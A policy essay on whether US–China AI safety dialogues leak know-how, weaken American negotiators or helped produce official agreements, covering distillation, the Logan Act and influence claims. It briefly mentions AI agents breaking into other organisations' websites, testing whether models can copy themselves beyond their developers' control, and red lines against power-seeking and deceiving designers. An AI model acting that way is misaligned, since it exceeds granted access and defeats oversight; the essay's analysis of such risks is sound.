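Explaining how to run a test is a second way to leak know-how. To find out the worst a model can do, testers try to bring out the dangerous ability with clever instructions or extra training. Anyone who explains how to test a model thoroughly for skill at cyberattacks therefore also explains how to make it better at them. So Guest and Williams recommend discussing tests for what they call evasive abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself onto a server its developer doesn't control. They find it hard to imagine how a rival could use that knowledge against the United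 States.

This distinction probably looked safer in May 2024 than it does now. Guest and Williams conceded that methods for testing whether a model can act on its own would help anyone build better AI agents. OpenAI's agents have since broken into other organisations' websites, which suggests that a system able to evade its own developer's controls may also be good at evading someone else's.

A third leak comes from safety methods that also make a model more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. This makes the model both easier to control and a better product. An American who explained an improvement to RLHF in detail would give a Chinese developer both benefits. Guest and Williams concede that many technical safety insights have this problem to some degree, and they don't try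 to settle how much proliferation a given gain in safety would justify.

### A meeting is not a joint project

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes further risks of technical cooperation on AI safety. One is that joint work may expose secrets outside AI. For example, two countries studying how AI might attack a power grid would have to discuss how their grids work. Another is sabotage, since a partner who helps write shared software can hide a backdoor in it. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum and Bengio is also a co-author, so this paper too comes partly from the organisers of IDAIS.

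They think rivals can work together more easily on shared safety standards, and on ways to verify claims about AI systems, than on shared infrastructure or model testing. Standards mostly contain information that is already widely known. Joint testing may require each side to give the other special access to its models and test systems, which either side could abuse.

Participants in a short meeting that ends in a public statement don't exchange code or run each other's models. They can still talk too freely over dinner, but that is a much smaller risk than a year of joint work. The risk from visits falls somewhere in between. Bucknall and colleagues note that an inspector checking how much computing power a data centre has could also learn about its security, and a visiting scientist might notice things that nobody meant to show him.

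The risk of sharing code also varies. Britain's safety institute has published its testing software, Inspect, so a Chinese laboratory can use it without a meeting or a partner. Writing new code together could allow sabotage, but Bucknall and colleagues suggest reducing that risk by developing the code in public and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw.

American and Chinese scientists collaborate more than those of any other two countries. China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author. Hawks who worry about what scientists tell each other have more reason to worry about joint research than about the IDAIS dialogues, because co-authors have to share their methods to finish a paper.

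### Easier ways to get American know-how

Guest, Aird and Heide wrote in their 2023 guide that safety dialogues probably add little to the spread of technical knowledge. A researcher who wants to share an insight can already publish it or present it at a conference. A researcher who thinks sharing it would be wrong will presumably keep quiet at a dialogue too, and may be especially careful in front of Chinese colleagues. Guest and colleagues say the exception is an insight that someone is happy to discuss but hasn't yet published.

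The exception matters because a useful insight can be very short. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its performance on many tasks. An American could share a trick like that over dinner. Researchers published this one, but others as short may still be private. The guide's argument is therefore stronger for professors, who usually publish their best ideas, than for company employees, who often may not.

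American companies also give away whole models. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, which anyone can download and modify, according to the Hindustan Times' *China's Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley*. The month before, the Trump administration had called for more such releases because it wanted American models, not Chinese ones, to become the world's standard. The companies still keep their best models closed, so China doesn't get everything this way. But the policy shows that the government will let some know-how go when it expects to gain.

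Chinese developers can also learn from the closed models through "distillation", which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing it to its Claude models on an industrial scale, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

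| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
| --- | --- |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it has reasons to stress the problem, since it competes with these laboratories and campaigns for export controls. But there is other evidence of distillation. In the same month, OpenAI told the House committee on competition with China that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models*.

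Some Chinese researchers openly use answers from American AI models to train Chinese ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from university research into industry (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, The Straits Times). In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, translated them, and made 10,750 training examples for a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They described the process in a published paper.

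A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, also crediting better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side mentioned anything learned at a dialogue. A few days of conversation, however careless, seems unlikely to help a Chinese developer as much as millions of answers from an American model.

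Only governments can do much about distillation. In Chengdu in July 2026, Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments. Bessent publicly threatened sanctions the same month. Distillation is a good argument for official talks, but not against the scientists' meetings.

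Know-how also flows from China to the United States. Cursor, an American coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, and Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, Nextgov reports. Two House committees are investigating both companies. *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, an opinion piece in a student paper, The Stanford Review, reports that Qwen models were the only ones a leading Stanford AI course allowed for final projects. It also quotes an unnamed researcher at a top AI laboratory who says that many of the exciting new papers on RLHF come from China. The piece doesn't prove much, but RLHF is one of the methods that Guest and Williams worried Americans might give away. If the researcher is right, Americans can now learn about it from the Chinese.

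### Has a dialogue ever leaked?

Guest and Williams explain how a leak could happen but name no case in which one did. Nor do the articles attacking Sanders's panel.

The lack of reported leaks shows very little, because few people could report one. Participants promise not to reveal who said what. Someone who gives away know-how may not notice, and whoever hears it has good reason to keep quiet. If American intelligence agencies found out, they would probably keep the case secret.

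The same problem affects the comparison with distillation. Anthropic can count exchanges with Claude because its servers record them, but a conversation over dinner leaves no record. The known cases therefore come mostly from routes that are easy to monitor. A hawk can fairly say that nobody knows how much has leaked from dialogues, though a large loss is unlikely because there are few meetings and most of their subjects are public.

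### What Americans learn

Information about China's AI is also valuable to the United States, and some of Beijing's strongest critics have asked for more of it. In May 2025 the House China Committee (2025) told the Commerce Department that national security required the United States to better understand, predict and prepare for China's progress in AI. The Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, both signed. They called the release of DeepSeek's R1 model that January a wake-up call and wanted to avoid further surprises.

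The committee wanted the US AI Safety Institute, which tests models for the government, to assess the most advanced Chinese models, compare them with American ones, help companies prevent theft and plan for future developments. It didn't propose dialogues. Testing is better than dialogue for learning what a released model can do, especially as Americans can download many Chinese models and examine them.

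But testing can't show what a Chinese laboratory checks before a release, whether its researchers are frightened by what they are building, or which advisers the government listens to. Americans can learn something about all three by talking to Chinese scientists. Guest and Williams add that Chinese experts may have safety practices that outsiders don't know about, since a survey the two rely on for good practices seems to have asked only people at Western institutions.

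Conversations can also correct exaggerated fears. Guest and Williams suspect that governments tend to overestimate rivals when they lack information, because security agencies assume the worst. An American who learns that a feared Chinese project is short of chips could help Washington avoid racing against an imagined threat. But conversations can also create such fears, because participants may hint at impressive secret projects that nobody in the room can verify. Guest and Williams suggest that a debriefing, like the one the Thailand team planned with the Pentagon, might help participants notice a distorted impression.

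The gains are also limited. If Chinese scientists are as guarded as Wheeler found the Chinese side in the nuclear talks, Beijing may learn more than Washington does. A safer agenda also reveals less about each side's abilities, so supporters can't easily claim both that the meetings reveal nothing sensitive and that they are a rich source of intelligence. The more modest claim that Americans learn how Chinese experts think and whom Beijing listens to fits better with an agenda of published research and red lines.

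Americans should also want China to have some of their know-how. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that these early locks were simple enough to describe without exposing sensitive weapons information. A reliable way to stop an AI system from copying itself might be a modern equivalent, if Americans could explain it without revealing how to build a better system.

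### Are officials safer talkers?

Officials are less likely to give away sensitive information by mistake. They have training in what to keep secret, advisers to check their prepared remarks, and a career to lose if they say too much. A professor at his first dialogue also has a career to lose, but may have neither the training nor the advisers. Universities do have rules, and researchers may have to check foreign partners against sanctions and export-control lists. Bucknall and colleagues describe the equivalent safeguards for cooperation between governments as opaque, so outsiders can't easily compare the two.

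But officials also have more to give away, and their choice of topics can reveal more. A professor who keeps returning to biological weapons may have been reading a worrying paper, but if an American official does the same, the Chinese delegation will suspect that he has seen test results. Good training prevents slips, but it's much harder for officials to hide their priorities when those are the subject of the meeting.

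The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects from the official talks adds to this risk. Guest and Williams, like Bucknall and colleagues, consider parts of model testing sensitive because methods that bring out a model's strongest performance also help people improve it. American officials can keep to harmless parts, such as how much access auditors should have, but scientists could do that too.

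Officials also disclose things deliberately. In April 2026 Bessent said at a public event that American AI was only three to six months ahead of China's, according to the Miami Herald. The same estimate from a scientist at a closed meeting might have alarmed a hawk. Bessent's remark isn't a leak by the IAPS definition, because a government may decide what to reveal about itself. Lawder reported that Bessent also told CNBC the talks would put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then "roll those out to the world", so the official plan includes spreading some American know-how.

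This gives hawks reasonable grounds to trust officials more. A cabinet secretary can weigh what the country gains by revealing something, whereas a scientist who reveals it to build trust makes that decision for everyone, perhaps without knowing what harm it would do.

However, the people who know most about building advanced models work for companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, not for the government or universities. The government has been consulting these companies about their new models. The 2023 guide suggests that a dialogue can leave out company researchers if it doesn't particularly need them. To say anything useful about testing, an official delegation will have to draw on what the companies have told it, while a professor can discuss published research without knowing any company secrets.

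## Do unofficial dialogues weaken Washington's position?

A scientist who gives away no secrets could still make an American negotiator's job harder. Hawks can argue that private Americans who meet Chinese counterparts may seem to offer things that only the government can deliver, that Beijing may use a friendlier channel to get around American officials, and that joint warnings may give Chinese voices more weight in American debates about regulation. Congress legislated against private diplomacy in 1799, but most of what hawks published on the subject in 2026 was about the last of these concerns, domestic influence.

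### What the Logan Act forbids

In 1798, while American and French ships were fighting an undeclared war, a Pennsylvania doctor named George Logan sailed to France on his own initiative and came back saying the French wanted peace. He had carried a letter of introduction from Thomas Jefferson, who was vice president but led the opposition. President Adams thought Logan had undermined his envoys to help Jefferson's party at the next election. Congress responded with the Logan Act, which made private diplomacy a crime.

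According to the Justice Department's *The Logan Act* (2020), a legal opinion from the last weeks of Trump's first term, prosecutors would have to prove that a US citizen communicated with a foreign government, or with one of its officers or agents, without the US government's authority. They would also have to prove that the citizen meant to influence the foreign government in a dispute with the United States or to defeat an American measure. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

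Nobody has ever served a prison sentence under the Logan Act. Prosecutors charged a Kentucky farmer in 1803 over a newspaper article and another man in 1852 over a letter to Mexico's president about a railway treaty, but convicted neither. The Congressional Research Service's *The Logan Act* (2018) suggests that concerns about free speech and the Act's vague wording probably explain why charges are rare. The Justice Department supported repeal in 1978, but its lawyers argued in 2020 that the Act is constitutional and still enforceable.

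### Does a scientists' statement come near it?

IDAIS participants have published joint statements, and in Beijing and Shanghai they also took their statement to senior Chinese officials. The table applies the Justice Department's reading to both actions.

| What prosecutors must prove | Publishing the statement | Taking it to Chinese officials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person is a US citizen | True of only some signatories | True of only some signatories |
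| The government gave no authority | Possibly | Possibly |
| The person communicated with a foreign government | No, because open letters and public advocacy don't normally count | Yes |
| The person meant to influence a specific dispute or defeat an American measure | Unlikely | Depends on what the person asked for |

The law therefore clearly doesn't cover a published statement. A private meeting with officials comes closer, but the Justice Department's lawyers don't think the law applies just because a subject involves a foreign government and is under debate. Asking Chinese officials to support a ban on AI systems that copy themselves would be very unlikely to break it. An American who urged them to refuse safety talks until Washington dropped its chip controls would face a much greater legal risk.

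The official talks have probably slightly increased the scientists' legal risk under the Logan Act. The lawyers say that a subject under negotiation may count as a "dispute" even when the talks are friendly, and that it makes no difference whether the citizen meant to help or to hinder. In theory, a professor who privately pressed a Chinese official to accept a particular definition of an AI incident could be prosecuted even if Bessent wanted the same definition. Given the Act's history, the risk of prosecution is tiny.

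Hawks who say Chinese scientists speak for Beijing would have the strongest case for using the Logan Act. If Xue Lan is an agent of the Chinese government, an American who bargains with him is dealing with that government. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't settle whether a professor who advises China's cabinet counts as an agent.

In 1917, soon after the United States entered the First World War, the State Department refused passports to Americans who wanted to attend a socialist peace conference in Stockholm. The secretary of state warned that attending would violate the Logan Act, but the department promised not to use the Act against unofficial meetings that discussed peace "in the abstract". It objected to Stockholm because some delegates had "at least a quasi-official status" from enemy governments. IDAIS resembles the meetings the department tolerated, since it discusses AI safety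 in general terms. Its Chinese participants are arguably quasi-official too, but the United States is not at war with China.

A government worried about who represents it also has milder options than prosecution. The president or the State Department can authorise private contacts, and the Justice Department says this requires no particular formality. The Thailand group that met Pentagon officials before leaving may have had something close to permission. The Congressional Research Service mentions a scholar's 1966 proposal to replace the ban with a duty to register, which would let officials know who was meeting whom without stopping the meetings.

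Senators have more freedom than the Logan Act's wording suggests. The Justice Department says they may gather information from foreign officials for their work in Congress but may not negotiate. Sanders asked his guests questions in public, so he stayed within that limit. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican who later complained about the panel, was himself accused of violating the Act after he and other senators wrote to Iran's leaders in 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *Conducting Foreign Relations Without Authority* reports that legal commentators disagreed about whether the letter was lawful.

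The Chinese side is unlikely to think that a computer scientist speaks for Washington. A former official is easier to misread, because he may return to government and his hosts may treat his opinions as a preview of the next administration's policy. Adams had roughly the same fear about Logan, who carried a letter from Jefferson. The problem is therefore more serious for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which includes former officials, than for IDAIS.

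### Can Beijing get round the negotiators?

The congressmen who passed the Logan Act worried about bargaining too. Representative Dana thought Logan's trip must have persuaded the French that they had "numerous friends in this country" and encouraged them to hold out. Another congressman conceded that a private proposal wouldn't bind the government but complained that officials would still have to "sit down and form an opinion" on it.

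This happened in a small way a few years later, when Spain used written opinions from prominent American lawyers to justify refusing to compensate Americans whose ships the French had condemned in Spanish ports. A Senate committee concluded that the lawyers had broken the law, but Jefferson's administration didn't prosecute them.

A Chinese negotiator could turn down an American request by citing a text that American scientists had signed. He might use the IDAIS statement from Venice, which calls on states to cooperate on AI safety despite their other disputes. He could say that America's own scientists want safety kept separate from rivalry, and that Washington shouldn't tighten chip controls while the talks continue. But an American negotiator could cite the same statement to refuse to discuss chips, which was the American position before the Geneva talks.

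To outflank American officials, Beijing would also need the scientists to give it something the officials were withholding. In Geneva the Chinese delegation complained about chip controls and asked for a larger role for the United Nations. Scientists cannot grant export licences or change American votes at the UN. At most, they can give Beijing an argument or some good publicity.

IDAIS met in Shanghai in July 2025, the same month the Trump administration published its plan for winning the AI race. The timing gave Beijing a good opportunity to present itself as the more responsible power, and a hawk may fairly dislike the contrast. But official talks on AI had lapsed, so there were no American negotiators to bypass. When official talks resumed in 2026, China sent a vice premier to meet Bessent.

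Sanders's panel fits the worry better because a senator has something to offer Beijing. In 1798 Congress feared that France would wait for the opposition to win power instead of dealing with Adams. By the same logic, Beijing would have less reason to make concessions to Bessent if it expected Congress to stop American data centres. But the bill to do so had little support, and Sanders was not working against the planned government talks. He told the panel's audience that putting AI safety on the summit's agenda was "a good start", according to Responsible Statecraft.

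Americans who keep calling for talks may also lead Beijing to demand more for holding them, which is why McGuire worries about concessions. But Trump and Bessent have both promoted talks, so Chinese negotiators can see how much Washington wants them, and the scientists' enthusiasm probably adds little.

### Claims of Chinese influence on the data-centre fight

The main document on domestic influence is the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), in which Sam Lyman alleges that foreign money and messages are helping to turn Americans against data centres. Lyman used to be Bessent's senior adviser and chief speechwriter. He published the paper on 18 May, four days after Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would start talking about AI.

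| Alleged channel | Evidence | Link to the Chinese government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State media | English-language items about data centres and electricity bills from the Chinese outlets CGTN, China Daily and Global Times, and similar material from Russia's RT | Direct for the Chinese outlets, which publish under their own names |
| Non-profits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai | About $278 million to six American groups between 2017 and 2023, and years of articles against chip controls | Alleged by Indian police and under investigation by House committees |
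| European donors | More than $39 million from foreign, mostly European, donors to 12 groups that oppose data centres | Thin; one foundation has paid for environmental work on China's Belt and Road building programme |

Lyman calls Sanders's panel "the culmination of an influence campaign". His evidence about the two guests is that Chinese state media often feature them. Zeng wrote an article for China Daily in 2022 on China's approach to AI ethics, and Xue told CGTN in February 2025 that American chip restrictions had pushed Chinese companies to innovate. This is a fair reason to expect them to defend Chinese policy, but it doesn't show that anyone in the three channels arranged the invitation. Lyman leaves open whether the channels coordinate. He also says Xue gave the CGTN interview less than three months before the panel, but the gap was 14 months.

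One of his claims became stronger with each retelling. In a case against an Indian news site, Delhi police accused the Chinese government of being the "ultimate paymaster" of Singham's network. Lyman first reports this correctly as a police charge, but in his conclusion he writes that the payments were "judicially identified" as coming from Beijing, although the document he cites is a police accusation, not a court finding. In June, Cotton told the Justice Department in a letter that "various investigations have found" the same thing (Sen. Cotton's office, 2026).

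Lyman also argues that the different channels all push for a data-centre moratorium. But their other aims differ. The groups funded by Singham have campaigned against American export controls, whereas the moratorium bill would also ban exports related to AI computing power, according to *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a conservative opinion piece in the Washington Free Beacon. A bill written to please Beijing would probably not restrict what Chinese companies can buy.

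Lyman has interests of his own, since the institute promotes Bitcoin and the expansion of American computing, and he used to work for Riot Platforms, a company that builds AI infrastructure. Domino Theory criticised the report for lacking independent investigation.

The evidence of secret Chinese activity is better, but the activity was small. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) traces the comments about electricity bills to people who probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. The operation reached only the lowest category on a scale researchers use to measure how far such campaigns spread. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, put the findings more strongly in *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), writing that the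 operators worked "on behalf of Beijing".

In August the social media company X said it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200, or one in a thousand, had posted on American AI and energy policy, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). This suggests that data centres were a minor subject for these accounts, though it doesn't show how many people read the posts.

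### How politicians used the claims

Several Republicans asked the administration to investigate foreign influence on opposition to data centers. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wrote in early June that there was "strong evidence" of it. *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* (Portuondo, 2026) points out that the reports he relied on show funding links and similar messages but no direct coordination between foreign governments and American campaigns. When a reporter asked Trump that day whether he was worried that China was funding the opposition, he said, "No, I'm not worried about it," and added that the two countries do things to each other.

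On 21 July Representative Lance Gooden of Texas and five other House Republicans wrote to the Justice Department (Rep. Gooden's office, 2026). They cited Lyman and OpenAI and asked whether groups that campaign on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). The Act requires people who speak in the United States for a foreign government or other foreign principal to say so publicly. The lawmakers also asked whether non-profit organisations were hiding foreign influence on technology policy.

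Critics of the theory mostly object that Chinese accounts and state media amplify American opposition to data centres but did not cause it. Samm Sacks, who studies technology in US–China relations, says in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) that Chinese state media are "riding that wave" of American division over AI. *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Michigan Public, 2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their own communities. Accounts with almost no readers are unlikely to have produced a majority that large. Food & Water Watch, which campaigns for a moratorium, attributes the opposition to rising energy bills and heavy water use.

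Ryan Fedasiuk, who criticised the panel, calling it part of a Chinese diplomatic campaign, also rejects this argument. He wrote on X that telling Americans who dislike AI that the Chinese Communist Party paid for their opinions was "not a winning political message". Domino Theory adds that a group linked to technology executives has paid influencers to praise AI and stoke fears about China, so foreign governments aren't the only ones quietly trying to sway the public.

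### Do the claims concern scientists' dialogues?

Lyman and Cotton both discuss Sanders's panel, but neither mentions IDAIS or the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Cotton singles out the panel's professor from Tsinghua, a university he links to Chinese military research. Gooden and his colleagues don't mention scientists. Their request could conceivably lead to questions about IDAIS, because the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which receives government money, partnered with the organisers of the Beijing meeting. But Americans who attend a meeting don't speak for the Chinese government just because the academy helped host it.

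Lyman comes closer than Bessent to stating the hawks' preference as a rule. He accepts that the United States and China may one day have to negotiate about AI safety. "But until then," he writes, an honest conversation about it "requires filtering any foreign influence". He therefore objects to Chinese scientists at a Senate event while allowing for official negotiations. He is the second person, after his former boss, whose own remarks fit both parts of the preference. He is talking about the American public debate, though, and a closed session in Venice would affect that debate only through any influence its statement later had.

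### What a Chinese signature adds

Joint statements could influence American policy in a way that these reports neglect. American scientists who warn that AI is dangerous still have to answer the usual argument that the US would lose a race with China if it slowed down. A Chinese scientist's signature on the same warning suggests that China might slow down too, and hawks are right to ask how strong that evidence is.

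Xue and Zeng can show that some well-connected Chinese experts share the fear expressed in a joint warning, but they can't promise that Chinese companies will slow down. A congressional aide would therefore be wrong to read the warning as a sign of Chinese restraint. Organisers could make this mistake less likely by stating plainly that the signatories don't speak for their governments.

Warnings about AI's dangers didn't start in China. The heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2026 thousands of AI company employees asked Washington to support an international effort to develop ways to pace the most advanced work. The Washington Free Beacon, which opposes an AI treaty because it doubts that treaties stop dangerous technology from spreading, reported both facts. At Sanders's panel,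 David Krueger made the most alarming forecast, estimating that companies could build superintelligence within five years. Beijing can repeat such warnings to suit its interests, but hawks would have to answer them even if no Chinese scientist had signed one.

Free speech is a good defence against attempts to ban these events. The Supreme Court ruled in 1965 that Americans have a right to receive political propaganda from a communist government without having to ask officials for it first. The Justice Department's lawyers don't think this ruling protects private diplomacy, but a public panel isn't diplomacy. Gooden's request is easier to reconcile with free speech because he asks for disclosure rather than a ban, and courts have repeatedly upheld FARA. Hawks can accept all this and still think that inviting Zeng and Xue was unwise.

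Official talks also give Beijing status, probably much more than a panel does. Xi hosted Trump in Beijing and visited Washington within five months, and Bessent called the countries "the two AI superpowers" when he announced that they would talk. On the panel, Xue and Zeng answered one senator's questions. A hawk can reply that a president gets something in return for granting that status, since Trump did get an incident channel, while Sanders's guests could offer only their opinions. That is a reason to prefer official talks only if the governments use the channel, and it doesn't show that the panel weakened Washington's position.

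## Did unofficial dialogues prepare what governments later agreed?

Participants in private dialogues often say that these meetings help governments reach agreements. If the dialogues helped produce an agreement that hawks like, it is awkward for hawks to praise the agreement and condemn the dialogues. But a dialogue that came before an agreement helped only if the governments would otherwise have agreed later, on less, or not at all.

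The best evidence that unofficial dialogues helped prepare official agreements is Biden and Xi's 2024 statement that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Brookings, Tsinghua and the nuclear statement

The Brookings–Tsinghua teams discussed nuclear weapons early. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, who wrote many of their scenarios, recalled that her first attempt included AI and nuclear use. She had wondered whether the two sides were ready to discuss that, and found that they were. She worded the scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. Her account appears in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of a webinar that participants held two months after the presidents met in Lima.

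At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese also played war games on the same team to see how an AI system's mistake might escalate. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity expert, said almost everyone stressed keeping a human in the loop. The two sides exchanged memos before the early rounds. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought the most useful memos explained how AI systems fail. A country that thinks its rival doesn't understand these failures has an excuse to rush out its own systems, and he believes the memos weakened that excuse.

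The teams published nothing about the dialogue for its first few years. On 5 April 2024 Brookings published an article in which the American organisers reported a common understanding with the Chinese team that humans, not AI systems, must keep control over the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi said nearly the same thing seven months later.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| October 2019 | The Brookings–Tsinghua teams hold their first round |
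| 2022 | The Pentagon publicly promises to keep a human in the loop |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree that their governments will talk about AI |
| 5 April 2024 | The American organisers report the teams' common understanding |
| 2 May 2024 | The State Department asks China and Russia to match the American pledge |
| 14 May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva |
| August 2024 | The Brookings–Tsinghua teams publish their glossary of AI terms |
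| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi make the nuclear statement in Lima |

Participants differ in how much credit they claim. Colin Kahl, who heads the American team, said at the webinar that the agreement had "come to light during our track two discussions" and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it. He didn't say the dialogue had caused the endorsement, though a listener could easily have thought so. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps fund the dialogue, went further and traced the progress to the glossary. That seems unlikely, because the first six terms the teams worked on concerned weapons and autonomy in general, and Washington was already asking Beijing for the pledge before the glossary came out. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* makes the boldest claim, that five years of the dialogue laid the groundwork for the presidents' decision.

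David Edelman claims much less. He said on the Brookings podcast that officials don't have time for "100-hour dialogues" and "50-page studies", so they rely on outsiders to find directions they might not have thought of. He didn't mention the nuclear statement. On the Tsinghua side, Sun Chenghao is similarly modest in the collection by Xiao and colleagues. He calls Track 2 a "supplementary channel" that can "eventually support official talks" and attributes the nuclear consensus to the two presidents.

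### The rival explanation

The United States didn't need the dialogue to think of the principle. When Paul Dean of the State Department asked Beijing and Moscow for the pledge on 2 May 2024, he said that Washington, Britain and France had already made it publicly, according to Fox News and The Japan Times (2024). Before the November 2023 summit, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Breaking Defense that the White House wanted to talk to China about limiting AI in nuclear command and control (*Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China*, 2023).

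The American position may even have come from the government. Kahl ran the Pentagon's policy office when the department published its 2022 promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and only later led the American team. So when the team told its Chinese counterparts that humans must have that control, it was also explaining existing American policy. The accounts don't show whether the two teams had agreed on this before 2022.

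Beijing's agreement still needs explaining. The Lima statement was the first time China had said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported. The fullest official account is *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. Sullivan writes that the Chinese are sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and that agreeing would put some distance between Beijing and Moscow, because Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies. He says the negotiation took more than a year. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) also mentions months of reported resistance. If Sullivan is right, the negotiation began before the Brookings article appeared.

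Sullivan has a reason to credit officials, since he was one. He calls Track 2 valuable but no substitute for government talks, and doesn't say whether it helped in this case. The newsletter AI Safety in China also credits official talks, but it treats the nuclear statement as a result of the Geneva meeting, which Sullivan says produced nothing significant.

MacCarthy and Schonander think each government had decided for its own reasons to keep humans in control, and that the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. If so, the dialogue can't have changed the policy. It could still have helped with the announcement, since Chinese experts who had spent years discussing the subject could tell their government that the American proposal wasn't a trick.

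There is no direct evidence that the unofficial dialogue prepared the governments' later agreement. It would help to have a Chinese official's recollection, an internal memo citing the teams' work, or an unusual phrase that passed from their text into the presidents'. The wording is similar, but "human control" was already a common phrase. The dialogue probably made agreement a little easier and showed Americans that it was possible, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that it laid the groundwork.

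Hawks who think Chinese experts say only what Beijing allows should give the April article more weight than this. On their view, the article was a sign that Beijing could accept the sentence, and Xi accepted it half a year later.

Hawks fear that private meetings will bring Americans round to Beijing's position. If the dialogue had any effect, it helped persuade Beijing to accept a position that Washington already held, which should also reassure them.

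### Did private talks put AI on the presidents' agenda?

Private talks may have influenced which subjects governments discussed more than what they agreed. A participant in the Thailand series told DefenseScoop that AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the results of the November 2023 summit without Track 2. The participant said the subject was so complicated that officials on both sides had to become comfortable with it before they could recommend it to their leaders. This person was anonymous and had an interest in crediting the talks, but the explanation is plausible. ChatGPT was also widely discussed by late 2023, so the presidents had other reasons to discuss AI.

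Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue with helping to lay the groundwork for Geneva. But Ryan Hass, a member of the dialogue, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared, because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they would achieve. Four and a half years of private talks hadn't prevented that, since only officials can settle an agenda with the other government.

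### The red lines and the official agenda of 2026

IDAIS published its red lines in Beijing in March 2024, two months before the Geneva talks. The table below pairs them with the nearest step that either government had announced by the end of November 2026.

| Red line | What the scientists wanted to rule out | Nearest official step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying and self-improvement | A system that copies or improves itself without human approval | None |
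| Power-seeking | A system that acts to gain undue power or influence | None |
| Help with weapons | A system that makes it much easier to design weapons of mass destruction | The protocol on terrorists and criminals that Bessent described |
| Cyberattacks | A system that carries out seriously harmful attacks on its own | The same protocol, and the incident channel |
| Deception | A system that misleads its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines | None |

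The governments took up the dangers of people misusing AI, or of accidents that spread across borders. They didn't adopt any of the scientists' limits on what developers may build. Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices, which might eventually cover deception or self-copying. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has suggested it should. He wants technical exchanges on how to contain a system and how to test one that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

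Some private groups came closer to the official agenda than IDAIS did in Beijing. In April 2024 the American organisers of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue urged the governments to discuss AI-enabled cyberattacks on hospitals, dams and power grids, and the release of dangerous pathogens (Brookings). The IDAIS statement from Venice called for incident reporting and contingency plans. In January 2026 an unofficial meeting hosted by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) concluded that cooperation was most likely on technical issues and on preventing incidents, and saw openings for talks about non-state actors who might use AI to get nuclear materials, according to the chair's summary (GCSP, *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy*, 2026).

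The Thailand series had worked on the hardest part of an incident channel, convincing the other side that an accident was an accident. In one exercise, an imaginary country's AI weapon killed another country's pilot because of a fault in its algorithm. The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe this explanation. By May 2024 they were drafting standards for investigating such accidents, so that the victim's government could trust that the cause would come out and that the weapon would stay out of service until engineers had fixed it. The public statements about the 2026 channel contain nothing that detailed.

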